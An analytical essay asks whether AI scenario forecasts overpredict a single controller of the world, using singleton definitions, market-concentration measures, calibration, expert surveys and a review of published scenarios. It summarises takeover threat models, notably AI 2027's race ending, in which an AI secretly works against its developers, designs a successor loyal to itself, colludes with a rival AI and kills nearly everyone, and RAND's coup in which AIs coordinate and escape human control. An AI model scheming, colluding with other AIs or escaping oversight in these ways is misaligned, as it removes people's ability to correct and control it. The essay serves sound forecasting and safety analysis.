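# Do AI scenario forecasts overpredict a single centralized power?

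## Kinds of centralization and what overprediction means

Many published scenarios for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) end with one company, one state or one AI system controlling the world. Critics think forecasters predict this outcome too often. They point to the 1960s, when some forecasters expected a few large central suppliers to sell computing over wires, as power companies sell electricity. Instead, the personal computer put the machines on people's desks. The critics think AI forecasters are repeating that mistake. Their opponents reply that AI differs from earlier technologies in ways that could let one leader get far ahead of everyone else.

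People still compare AI with earlier computing. Michael Ahn argues in *How AI's future will echo the rise of the PC* (2026) that today's AI resembles the mainframe era, when users depended on large central machines, and that technologies that start out centralized often become personal and distributed. Two months later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a future in which intelligence is a utility like water or electricity and "people buy it from us on a meter", according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* (2026).

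Ahn was talking about where computation happens, and Altman about who sells it. Neither was talking about control of the world. A world with a single seller of metered intelligence could still have nearly two hundred independent governments. People use "centralized" for computation, sales and political control, and much of the dispute comes from switching between these meanings.

### Singletons, decisive advantages and unipolar worlds

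The most extreme outcome is a "singleton", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". That agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

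Bostrom's definition of a singleton covers much more than dictatorships. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a friendly superintelligent machine, provided nobody else was powerful enough to thwart it. A singleton doesn't need a central office. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, Bostrom would count them as one agency. A moral code could also be a singleton if its followers favored one another so strongly that holdouts found it in their interest to join.

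A singleton also doesn't have to be uniform inside. It could contain many kinds of independent agents with conflicting goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants could set its aims by voting. A machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions, such as basic security, and otherwise interfere so little that people hardly noticed it. For Bostrom, the common feature of all these arrangements is that they can solve global coordination problems such as arms races.

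Forecasting a singleton is different from forecasting tyranny. Bostrom thinks singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and even suggests that people might create a good one early to stop a single state or small group from using a technological lead to harm everyone else. The danger is that if a singleton goes bad, there are no independent states outside it. When an ordinary state goes bad, other states can overtake it, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for reformers.

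Bostrom's "singleton hypothesis" is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom calls this an open question but thinks it is "more likely true than not". One reason is the long historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. Another is that better surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI could make a singleton easier to build and keep. An agency with a big enough lead in AI could also use it to stop others from catching up. But Bostrom notes that cryptography could make strong central control harder, and that people who judged a singleton too risky might resist it.

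The historical argument looks like the weakest of these. Political units have grown over ten thousand years, but not steadily, and United Nations membership rose from 51 states in 1945 to 193 today, largely because empires broke up. The word "eventually" matters more for the present question, because it leaves the hypothesis without a date. The hypothesis also allows any route, including slow agreement among governments. Someone could consistently give it a 60 percent chance and give only a 2 percent chance to one AI company ruling the world by 2040. Bostrom's opinion is therefore poor evidence of how likely anyone thinks an AI takeover is.

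Scenarios in which AI leads to a singleton usually involve a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarizes the chapter on this subject in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. She separates the question of whether one AI project will gain such an advantage from the question of whether it will then use the advantage to form a singleton, which it could choose not to do.

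The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, an undated reference entry, adds that whether a capability gives such an advantage depends on the period, since a weapon that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve little now. It also notes that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it. The American monopoly on atomic bombs between 1945 and 1949 shows why this difference matters. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* uses that period to introduce Bostrom's view that a machine may not be held back from exploiting a decisive advantage by the things that hold humans back, such as a reluctance to stake everything on a coin toss. But it is doubtful that the United States had such an advantage. The political scientist Nuno Monteiro (2011), in *Unrest Assured*, classes those years as bipolar or as an unbalanced kind of multipolarity, because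 the Soviet Union had unquestioned superiority in conventional forces on the Eurasian landmass.

Monteiro studies the "unipolar" world, which is much less centralized than a singleton. It has one great power, with no competitor. It also has many legally equal states, which distinguishes it from an empire, and it is anarchic, meaning that the leading state cannot control what all the others do. If the leading state could control the external behavior of every other state, Monteiro would call it a hegemon and the system a hierarchy.

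AI writers often use "unipolar" and "multipolar" differently from political scientists. *Multipolar Scenarios* (Raemon and Dakara, 2024) defines a multipolar scenario as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. The world of the 1990s was multipolar by that definition, but by Monteiro's it was the clearest unipolar system in history. The political scientists' usage is more useful because it leaves room for a leader who is far ahead but not in charge. They call a world unipolar when one actor is far ahead of all others in power, and multipolar when there are several powers and none can dictate to the rest.

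### Market concentration, and concentration at one layer

Economists mean something else again by concentration: the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market's sales or capacity. The standard measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. To calculate it, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) explains, one squares each firm's percentage share of the market and adds up the results:

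HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If a market has n firms of equal size, each share is 100/n and the index is 10,000/n. Squaring gives extra weight to large firms, so unequal shares raise the index even for the same number of firms.

| Market | Calculation | Index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten equal firms | 10 × 10² | 1,000 |
| Four equal firms | 4 × 25² | 2,500 |
| Four firms with 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent | 30² + 30² + 20² + 20² | 2,600 |
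| One firm | 100² | 10,000 |

American competition agencies treat a market between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated and anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

Even an index value of 10,000, a complete monopoly, does not amount to a singleton. A monopolist cannot levy taxes or redraw borders. Others police its market, and courts can order it to split up. Antitrust agencies have authority over the firms in the table, and the index exists partly to help them exercise it. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* (2023), they presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves the market above 1,800.

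A singleton could also exist without concentrated markets. A democratic world republic would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, but it might have so many competing bakeries that the index for bread would be close to zero. The index also does not measure how much governments and armies depend on a product. A monopoly could give its owner political leverage if they depended on the product and could not replace it, but the only manufacturer of a rarely used type of zipper would also score 10,000.

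The index also depends on how the market is defined. For AI, the market could reasonably be any of the layers through which it reaches users, including chips, data centers, models and applications. If one chipmaker supplied four equally large model developers, whose models ran inside thousands of small applications, the index would be 10,000 for chips, 2,500 for models and near zero for applications. Whether AI was concentrated in this example would depend on which layer was measured.

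Ahn's forecast is mixed in this way, with dispersal at one layer and continued concentration at another. Ahn expects the most advanced models to still need central training, while phones and laptops take over adapting them to each person's habits and data. If the forecast comes true, we will learn a good deal about where people's AI runs and much less about who decides what the underlying models can do.

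### Four cases that test the definitions

Suppose three cloud computing firms have market shares of 30, 20 and 15 percent, and thirty-five small firms have 1 percent each. The three leaders have almost two thirds of all sales, yet the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is only 1,560, which is moderate by the American standard. With larger shares, it would easily pass 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market. In neither case does any of the three dictate to the other two, let alone to a government. This is market concentration at one layer, and anyone who cites it as a step toward a singleton should explain the remaining steps.

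The United States in the 1990s came closer. It was the only great power left, and by 2010 it accounted for close to half of the world's military spending, by Monteiro's figures. But other states had nuclear weapons, and Russia and China met Monteiro's test for a "major power", which is a plausible chance of avoiding defeat in an all-out defensive war. The United States could not remove every threat to its supremacy and did not set other countries' taxes, so it lacked both of the powers Bostrom lists. Unlike a singleton able to block every challenger, it was also open to challenge. By 2023 scholars disagreed about whether its dominance had already ended. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued that the world was still unipolar, while a reply carried by the Cato Institute called unipolarity "an artifact of the past".

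A treaty that one AI enforces worldwide is harder to classify. If the treaty bans a single class of weapon and its members can withdraw or switch the AI off, the states are still the highest authority and the AI is their tool. If nobody can withdraw and the AI can defeat any attempt to build a rival to it, the AI has Bostrom's first power. It is less clear whether it has the second, control over major features of its domain, because it never touches taxes or borders. But Bostrom writes of an *ability* to exert such control, and allows for a machine that confines itself to minimal tasks. An AI that could intervene more widely but never does would therefore probably meet his definition.

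A commenter on Grace's post proposed an even more limited version, a singleton that only restrains harmful evolutionary pressures. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that such a singleton would not be very important, and doubted that the idea had a clear meaning. If the most limited versions count, a singleton becomes much more probable and much less alarming, so a probability means little unless the forecaster says which version it covers.

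The last case is a world in which every government, army and business runs one company's model, so the index at the model layer is 10,000. Grace notes that AI could outperform the rest of humanity combined and still have no decisive strategic advantage, because its copies might answer to different parties rather than act as a single strategic unit. Grace describes this as the usual outcome for new technologies. The company might sell versions that each customer adapts to its own goals. Its AI would then have taken over the world in some sense, but the agents doing the work would act for much of society.

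Two details could reverse that verdict. First, the company might have hidden control over the model. If it can shut the model off everywhere, or has trained it to obey a secret instruction, the many governments are independent only until the company acts. Second, the copies might agree among themselves. Pablo's entry on singletons for the EA Forum, a discussion site, requires only that humanity "behave roughly like a coherent agent", and Bostrom's account of how shared values could produce a singleton suggests that copies with identical aims might meet a similar standard without anyone giving orders.

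Similarity alone does not amount to centralized power. Ahn imagines every investment firm relying on the same model, so that one flawed assumption spreads through the whole market at once. The market would be seriously vulnerable, but nobody would be in control of it.

### Measuring overprediction

A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future, while a forecast gives the probability of an outcome. Only forecasts can be measurably too high or too low.

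For forecasts whose outcomes are known, the measure is simple. Add up the stated probabilities and divide by the number of forecasts, then subtract the share of the predicted events that happened:

overprediction = average stated probability − observed frequency

Medical statisticians run the same check on models that predict disease. *Calibration* (2019), a guide to testing such models, calls it "mean calibration" and says that a model overestimates risk in general when its average predicted risk is higher than the share of patients who fall ill.

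Suppose forecasters made twenty predictions that one firm would capture some new industry, with an average probability of 30 percent, and it happened twice. The observed frequency is 10 percent, so they overpredicted by 20 percentage points. Some of that could be bad luck. If the true chance was 30 percent each time and the cases were independent, two or fewer successes would still occur about 3.5 percent of the time. But technology forecasts from the same decade are seldom independent. A single development, such as the cheap microprocessor, can make a whole group of them wrong, so twenty forecasts may provide little more evidence than two or three independent ones.

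No singleton forecast has resolved. The singleton hypothesis has no deadline, so the passing of time can never prove it false. A forecast with a deadline can be tested, but only against one outcome. Suppose one person gives a singleton by 2035 a 40 percent chance and another gives it 5 percent. If 2035 arrives without one, the first person will have assigned 60 percent to what happened and the second 95 percent. That favors the second person's forecast by a factor of about 1.6, which is weak evidence.

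The remaining evidence is indirect. Past forecasts of similar outcomes have resolved, and a record of failure among them would count against new ones if the old cases belong in the same reference class, meaning the set of past cases used to estimate the odds in a new one. Many scenarios also include earlier predictions that readers can check. For example, a scenario that ends with one company in control usually gives that company a growing lead some years before. Even if such a prediction is correct, the ending may not follow, and an error weakens the case for the ending only if the ending depended on that prediction.

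In a second, looser sense, overprediction means giving an outcome more probability than the evidence warrants. A forecast can do this before anything has resolved. Testing for it means examining the forecast's arguments, which produces no score, and people who disagree about the mechanism will disagree about the result.

### The charge in premises

The critics' case, set out as an argument, runs:

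1. AI scenarios give heavy weight to an ending in which a single actor controls the world.
2. Comparable forecasts of centralization, above all the 1960s forecasts about computing, failed.
3. AI resembles those earlier cases in the respects that made the forecasts fail.

Therefore the weight that AI scenarios give to a single controller is too high.

Stated probabilities, where they exist, are much better evidence of how likely scenario authors think centralization is than a count of endings. If six scenarios in ten end with a single controller, their authors don't necessarily think the chance is 60 percent. An author may write up an unlikely outcome because it would matter a great deal, or because readers could still do something about it. Grace reports a similar suggestion from Bostrom, that people who want the greatest impact might plan for situations in which large powers are not paying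 attention, since their own efforts would count for more there.

The record of failed forecasts is subject to selection bias because people remember the predictions that went spectacularly wrong. A fair sample has to include industries that did centralize, and it has to compare similar kinds of centralization. If the 1960s forecasts had come true in full, a handful of large computing suppliers would have answered to national governments. That is market concentration at one layer, whereas the AI scenarios being criticized describe a singleton, or at least a decisive strategic advantage.

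How much that mismatch weakens the critics' case depends on how an AI project would gain centralized power. If a company must dominate its market before it can dominate anything else, a history of failed predictions about market dominance counts heavily against the larger claim. That history counts much less if a project could gain such power through a sudden jump in capability, without ever holding most of the market.

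Even if forecasters overpredict a single controller, that outcome may not be very unlikely. If the right probability were 15 percent and forecasters had been saying 40, they would have overpredicted by 25 points, but there would still be about a one in seven chance of it happening.

Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. Christiano, in a guest section of Grace's post, argues that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at most stay within one country or coalition during a war. Anyone who expects AI to give a small group a decisive advantage therefore has to explain why AI is unusual. The main explanation Christiano finds in Bostrom is an abrupt increase in productivity, which he considered conceivable but unlikely. If such a jump is a real possibility, the failure of the 1960s forecasts is weak evidence about AI, because no computing supplier of that decade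 had a machine that could design its own successor.

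## How often AI scenarios end with a single controller

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known AI scenario of recent years, has two endings, and both leave one authority in charge of the world. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses its AI systems to speed up its own AI research. According to Rodriguez and Cox, millions of people have read the scenario, including Vice President Vance. Most prominent scenarios end differently, which makes the critics' first premise harder to establish.

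### The two endings of *AI 2027*

OpenBrain's competitors trail it by three to nine months. DeepCent, its Chinese rival, is about six months behind in mid-2026 and two months behind by September 2027. By then OpenBrain's safety researchers have signs that their best system, Agent-4, is secretly working against them. The story splits on how a committee of company managers and government officials votes on whether to keep using Agent-4.

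In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 instead of the company. Agent-5 makes itself indispensable to officials and by mid-2028 has almost complete control of OpenBrain's computers. The Chinese AI has its own goals, different from Agent-5's. The two systems talk their governments into an arms buildup and then, in 2029, into a peace deal under which both countries replace their AIs with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1. Consensus-1 has no rival and serves the two AIs that designed it, although its official purpose is to help America and China flourish. In mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

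Consensus-1 is a singleton in Bostrom's sense. It came from a merger between two AIs that preferred a bargain to a war, not from one country leaving the other far behind. DeepCent was about three months behind in late 2027. Evidence that the leading developers are close together therefore doesn't rule out this ending.

In the slowdown ending, the same committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds successors whose reasoning people can read. Power still becomes concentrated. Using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, the president shuts down the AI projects of the five trailing American companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent. Ten to twenty executives and officials now control the AIs. By 2030 a bloodless, AI-planned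 coup has toppled the Chinese government, and countries are joining a world government with United Nations branding and "obvious U.S. control".

Kokotajlo and colleagues leave open who ends up ruling this world. They consider it plausible that the committee hands its power to Congress and eventually to the public, and also plausible that it keeps that power indefinitely. Both outcomes look like a singleton, though the first could be democratic.

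The race ending is closer to a forecast than the slowdown ending. The team calls the scenario its "best guess" and says its goal is predictive accuracy. It wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible at each step, then went back to the vote and looked for the most likely way for humans to stay in control. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, calls the race ending the only realistic one and says the slowdown depends on "wildly optimistic miracles".

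The team expects the single controller depicted in *AI 2027* but wants neither of the scenario's endings. In 2026 it published a recommendation, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions, the feedback loops in which AI speeds up AI research and so produces better AI. Rodriguez and Cox write that under this plan superintelligence arrives only in 2040, after a decade spent partly on spreading the technology's power widely. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the team's hope for "multiple companies across multiple countries" that advance slowly and openly.

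In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that the step from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it would probably be explosive, and that if it was fast enough, one project would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. He also devoted a chapter to worlds with many competing powers, and warned that such a world could still come under a single controller later.

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the American government would take charge of building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He expected whoever built it first to gain a decisive military advantage, and he wanted that to be the United States and its democratic allies. Other states would survive, and he hoped to offer China a deal from a position of strength, so his scenario is closer to a unipolar world than to a singleton.

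### Scenarios for policymakers

Think tanks have mostly written sets of scenarios, in which single controllers are much rarer. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organization RAND, describes eight futures for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. The futures form a grid with two rows, one where a single actor leads AGI development and one where several actors race closely. The four columns give the geopolitical result: AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because something stops its development.

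The four futures in the single-actor row end very differently:

- In "The New '90s", the American government controls AGI development directly and foreign competitors are more than a year behind.
- In "Authoritarian Advantage", AGI suits centralized regimes, so China gains influence abroad while unemployment and unrest weaken the United States.
- In "The AGI Coup", AIs built by a few companies coordinate with one another, escape human control and become the dominant geopolitical actor.
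- In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", China fears falling permanently behind and takes radical action, perhaps against Taiwan, that could lead to war.

"Centralized" in this grid describes how AGI gets built, so counting all four scenarios in the centralized row as single-controller endings misreads it. Only the coup comes close to a singleton, and even there Pavel and colleagues write that the AIs determine "much of global policy", not all of it. Two of the others put one state ahead of the rest, and the last has no winner.

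The other row has four futures. In the first, a coalition of democracies takes the lead. In the second, the United States and China settle into a second cold war with roughly equal AGI. In the third, AGI becomes so cheap that states lose power to companies, criminals and political radicals. In the fourth, an accident frightens governments into a treaty restricting AGI, but both countries quietly evade it.

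The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, published five scenarios in July 2025, each with two endings. CFG's *The future of AI* sorts them by whether AI automates its own research and whether one actor dominates development. In "Plateau", progress stalls and small models spread to phones and laptops. In one ending, the world is calm and AI tools are cheap and useful. In the other, a company releases a powerful open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), and hackers remove its safeguards. "Diplomacy" ends either with a global licensing system, under which a few licensed firms dominate the market, or with a failing pause amid great-power rivalry.

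"Big AI" is the most relevant of these scenarios because extreme market concentration does turn into political power in it. Five American companies dominate AI agents. In the ending "Silicon blackmail", Washington blocks the training of large open-weight models, and the companies quietly divide up the global market. Those still operating in Europe threaten to leave unless the European Union weakens its rules. The EU refuses, the companies pause their services, and Europe scrambles to keep essential digital systems running. In the other ending, a European developer has a competitive model, so Europe can resist the pressure, and four of the five companies stay. Whether the companies can coerce Europe or have to bargain with it depends on whether customers have a substitute. Even in "Silicon blackmail", the five firms can badly hurt a government but can't govern in its place.

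The most skeptical of the think-tank studies is *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). It assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without judging whether or when that will happen. It then follows the United States and China through four phases: both pursue AGI, one is on the verge of it, one has it, and both have it. CNAS argues that building AGI first would not automatically bring dominance, because the state would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence at a reasonable cost, and might fail. It also recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first, which would be pointless if being first guaranteed dominance.

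In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang reached a multipolar result from more dramatic assumptions. They agreed that superintelligence could give one state dominance over the others. They argued that rivals would therefore sabotage any project that came close, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, with strikes on data centers. The threat of sabotage would keep several powers in place, much as nuclear deterrence does.

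### Scenarios with no winner

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on emerging technologies, says in its post *Multipolar AI is Underrated* that most plausible scenarios with short timelines "lean heavily toward centralized" outcomes. In the hopeful ones, AI companies work closely with a government or the government takes them over. In the bad ones, an AI singleton breaks out. The post argues that multipolar worlds, where power is dispersed, deserve more attention than scenario writers have given them, though it doesn't claim they are more likely. It proposes technologies that might support such worlds, such as privacy tools and specialized research assistants that keep people involved.

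Some scenarios are multipolar, including some of the field's older ones, and several of these end badly. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), Paul Christiano rejected the picture of one malicious AI that surprises its creators and seizes a decisive advantage. He expected failure to involve many systems. Society would get better at pursuing measurable goals, such as reducing reported crime, but lose the ability to pursue what it actually wanted. Some systems would also learn to seek influence, and a shock such as a war could make many of them fail together.

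Andrew Critch described a related failure in 2021, in which companies automate their management and operations and begin trading mostly with other automated companies. Each step makes commercial sense, but the network becomes too complicated for anyone to steer or stop, and it eventually uses up resources that people need to survive. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the idea from companies to governments and culture. These institutions serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. If AI replaces that work, the institutions no longer depend on people, and humans could lose their influence without anyone planning it.

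All three accounts separate whether humanity loses control of the future from whether a single actor gains it, two questions that *AI 2027* answers together. Humanity could lose control even if no single actor gained it.

Eric Drexler and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are less pessimistic. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes advanced AI as a large collection of specialized services, including services that develop other services, with no need for a single agent with its own goals. It mainly describes how the technology is organized, and one company or state could in principle own all the services. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, while people and existing institutions stay in control. They also worry that trying to limit powerful AI to a few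 trusted actors would itself concentrate power.

### The count

The table sorts these endings by who holds final power. "One power ahead" means one state or coalition leads the others without controlling them.

| Scenario | Who holds final power | Single controller? | Authors' view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | One AI project, or its AI | Yes | Likely if the transition is fast |
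| Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness* | A state-led project and its allies | One power ahead | Likely |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | One AI | Yes | Likely ("best guess") |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | A world government under American control | Yes | Possible |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Several states that deter one another | No | Likely |
| Pavel and colleagues, single-actor row (4 endings) | The United States; China; a coalition of AIs; nobody | One yes, two with one power ahead, one no | Important |
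| Pavel and colleagues, several-actor row (4 endings) | A coalition of democracies; rival states (two endings); many small actors | One with one power ahead, three no | Important |
| CFG, "Plateau", "Big AI" and "Diplomacy" (6 of its 10 endings) | Governments and several firms | No | Important |
| CNAS, last phase | The United States and China | No | Important |
| Christiano | Many AI systems | No | Likely form of failure |
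| Critch | A network of automated companies | No | Possible |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions that no longer need people | No | Possible |
| Drexler | Owners of many AI services | No | Likely |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Existing governments and firms | No | Likely |

Four of these 25 endings, or 16 percent, have a single controller. Another four have one power ahead, which brings the combined share to 32 percent. Seven of the 25 are endings that their authors consider likely, in some cases under certain conditions. Of those seven, two have a single controller and a third has one power ahead, for a combined share of 43 percent. Some of the classifications are debatable. For example, a global licensing system that no country could leave might qualify as a singleton, which would move one of CFG's endings into the "yes" column.

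These percentages don't estimate how likely a single controller is. Half of RAND's futures have a single leading developer because the grid has two rows. A third row, for two equal leaders, would have reduced the share to a third even if expectations about the future had stayed the same. Pavel and colleagues also chose the futures for their impact and included some they considered improbable, because they thought governments should prepare for unlikely disasters. They asked 26 experts which of several early scenarios seemed most likely, but published only the themes of the answers, without a tally. The experts were uncertain about centralization. They did not know how much computing power, data and energy AGI would require, and thought export controls and government funding could push development toward or away from centralization.

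CFG's method has the same limitation, though it looks more systematic. CFG began with nine yes-or-no questions about the future, such as whether one developer would be at least a year ahead of its competitors. Of the 512 possible combinations of answers, it discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest. One discarded combination was a peaceful, dispersed future with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse. CFG left it out because futures with misuse were more useful to policymakers, "not because it is unlikely".

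In its notes, CFG explains that it left "decisive strategic advantage", which it defined as AI that can undermine nuclear deterrence, off its list of core questions. It thought such an advantage was a likely consequence of superintelligence, so a separate question would have added little. CFG therefore seems to believe that one of the main routes to a single controller is open, even though most of its published scenarios end with power dispersed.

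Calling a scenario a "best guess" is a stronger claim than calling it "important", but it still doesn't give a probability. Suppose the *AI 2027* team gave the race ending a 25 percent chance and spread the rest evenly over fifteen different stories. The race ending would be its best guess by a wide margin, but would still probably not happen. The total probability of a single controller could be much higher than 25 percent, though, because some of the other fifteen stories might also end with one.

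### What experts expect when asked directly

The most useful recent survey comes from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses collected between April 30 and June 16, 2026. Respondents used a 0-to-100 slider to estimate how widely the ability to build frontier AI, the most capable AI of the time, would be spread in 2035. One end meant that two or three actors could build it, and the other that dozens could independently.

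CFR reports that 46 percent expected concentration and 54 percent expected diffusion. The 46 percent appears to include everyone on the concentrated half of the slider, not only those who predicted exactly two or three developers. Answers clustered toward the two ends, and only 10 percent fell between 40 and 60. Brandt and Segal suggest that respondents may have split because they disagreed about whether adding computing power will keep improving AI, or simply because they understood "diffusion" differently.

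Age divided the respondents more than one might expect:

| Age group | Respondents | Expecting concentration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 35 to 49 | 65 | 61% |
| 50 to 64 | 64 | 53% |
| 65 and older | 95 | 32% |

The gap between the youngest and oldest groups is too large to be explained by chance in groups of this size. It hardly affects the total, since weighting the three groups equally would raise the concentrated share only to about 49 percent. The gap may be because older respondents have seen more predictions of lasting technological dominance fail, which would fit the critics' argument, or because they follow AI less closely. The published figures don't separate these explanations.

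Respondents also judged how certain events would change the outcome. More than 60 percent thought that concentration would follow if a government nationalized a leading AI company, or if AI caused a serious accident. More than 65 percent thought that a major open-source frontier release, or a coalition of poorer countries pooling computing power, would spread the capability. Fifty-three percent thought that a conflict between the United States and China would concentrate it, and 43 percent thought that a binding international treaty would, which surprised Brandt and Segal. They suspect that respondents had nuclear arms control in mind, which limits how many countries have the weapons. Most respondents (54 percent) expected large protests against AI to have little effect, while 22 percent expected them to lead to concentration and 25 percent to diffusion.

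Nationalization is a turning point in *Situational Awareness*, and the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* includes a softer version. The survey supports the idea in both stories that nationalization would concentrate power, but it doesn't estimate how likely nationalization is.

The survey's main weakness as evidence for the critics' premise is that its most concentrated answer, two or three developers, is still far from a singleton. Those developers could be fierce rivals in different countries, each answerable to a government. Someone who expected one company to rule the world would have had to choose the same end of the slider as someone who expected three evenly matched laboratories. The answers on governance also point away from a singleton. More than 80 percent expected little coherence in the world's AI rules by 2035, with full coherence defined as all major countries following common, enforced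 rules. Bostrom's singleton could come about through agreement among governments, and few of these experts expected agreement even on AI. However, nearly 70 percent thought that frontier laboratories would gain the most political leverage of any nonstate actors.

The sample is narrow. CFR emailed the survey to its own members and to members of a network of partner institutes, and Brandt and Segal say the results are not statistically representative. Among those who gave details, 84 percent were based in North America and 41 percent were 65 or older. Only 17 percent named AI or computer science research as their main field. Of the 362 responses, 237 covered every section. The survey is decent evidence of what the American foreign policy establishment believed in the spring of 2026, but much weaker evidence of what AI researchers or experts in China believed.

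An older survey addresses the question more directly. In 2021 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett contacted 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The survey asked them to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent loss, and to judge how likely it was to have happened through each of several types of scenario. These included a takeover by a single superintelligent system, Christiano's many-system failures, war and deliberate misuse. No scenario came out clearly ahead, even though the single-superintelligence scenario was most familiar in this community, and respondents put considerable weight on possibilities that were not listed. However, the survey predates ChatGPT and leaves out worlds in which one actor takes control and no catastrophe follows.

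### Whose forecasts fit the premise

The premise fits one group of writers well, those who expect AI to automate AI research within a few years, with explosive effects. Bostrom, Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* all put a single dominant actor at the center of their main story, and the Foresight Institute noticed the same tendency in scenarios with short timelines. But *AI 2027* attaches no probabilities to its endings, so the claim that it gives this outcome "heavy weight" is an interpretation of phrases such as "best guess", and Aschenbrenner's dominant state would still have to coexist with other states.

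The premise that forecasters predict a single controller doesn't fit the think tanks, whose scenarios show what they consider worth preparing for rather than what they predict, or the foreign policy experts, who are split over a much milder kind of concentration. It is plainly false of Christiano, Critch, Drexler, Narayanan and Kapoor. A fair criticism would therefore target forecasts of an early intelligence explosion, and critics would have to answer the reasons those forecasters give for expecting one project to win.

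## The argument that one AI project could take control

Writers who expect an early intelligence explosion mostly reach a single controller by the same argument. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call it the "dominance doctrine" and find versions of it in Aschenbrenner's essay, in *Superintelligence Strategy*, and in the writings of Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. It runs:

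1. AI systems take over most of the work of AI research.
2. Progress speeds up, because it no longer has to wait for human researchers.
3. A project that was slightly ahead in time becomes far ahead in capability.
4. It uses its AI to develop weapons, defenses and industries that nobody else can match, which gives it a decisive strategic advantage.
5. It uses the advantage to stop all rival AI programs, by threat or by force.

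The first project doesn't have to start far ahead. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, because a few months might separate AI that is about as capable as people from AI that is far more capable. In a pitch deck quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Anthropic predicted that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

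The doctrine also assumes that the winners can control their own AI. If they can't, the AI may end up in charge, as in the race ending of *AI 2027*, but the world would still have a single controller.

### How much a lead is worth

The value of a lead in time depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose every project's capability multiplies by g each year, and the leader is L months ahead of a follower. Then:

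leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = g^(L/12)

| Yearly growth in capability | Two-month lead | Six-month lead | Twelve-month lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3-fold | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 30-fold | 1.8 | 5.5 | 30 |
| 1,000-fold | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 |

If capability triples each year, a project with a two-month lead is only 1.2 times as capable as its follower. If capability grows a thousandfold each year, the same lead makes it 3.2 times as capable, and a six-month lead makes it 32 times as capable. The follower still reaches each milestone two or six months late, but capability grows far more during that delay.

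If growth is steady, the factor never changes. The gap keeps widening, as the dominance doctrine requires, only if better AI also improves faster. In the simplest model of that feedback, a project's growth rate is proportional to the capability of its own AI, so AI that is twice as good improves twice as fast. Under this rule capability becomes infinite at a finite date. Nothing real can do that, but the model shows how a gap behaves on the way up. If the leader is R months from its date, and the follower is on the same path L months behind:

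leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = 1 + L/R

If AI capability grows hyperbolically, it approaches infinity at a finite date. A project two months ahead of its follower on that curve is 1.17 times as capable a year before that date, twice as capable two months before it, and almost ten times as capable one week before it. The race looks close until near the end, so a close race today is weak evidence against the argument that one project could take control.

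Both formulas assume that none of the leader's discoveries leak to the follower and that the projects share no bottleneck, such as a chip supplier that holds them all to the same pace. To conclude from either formula that one project could control the world, one must also assume that capability converts into power.

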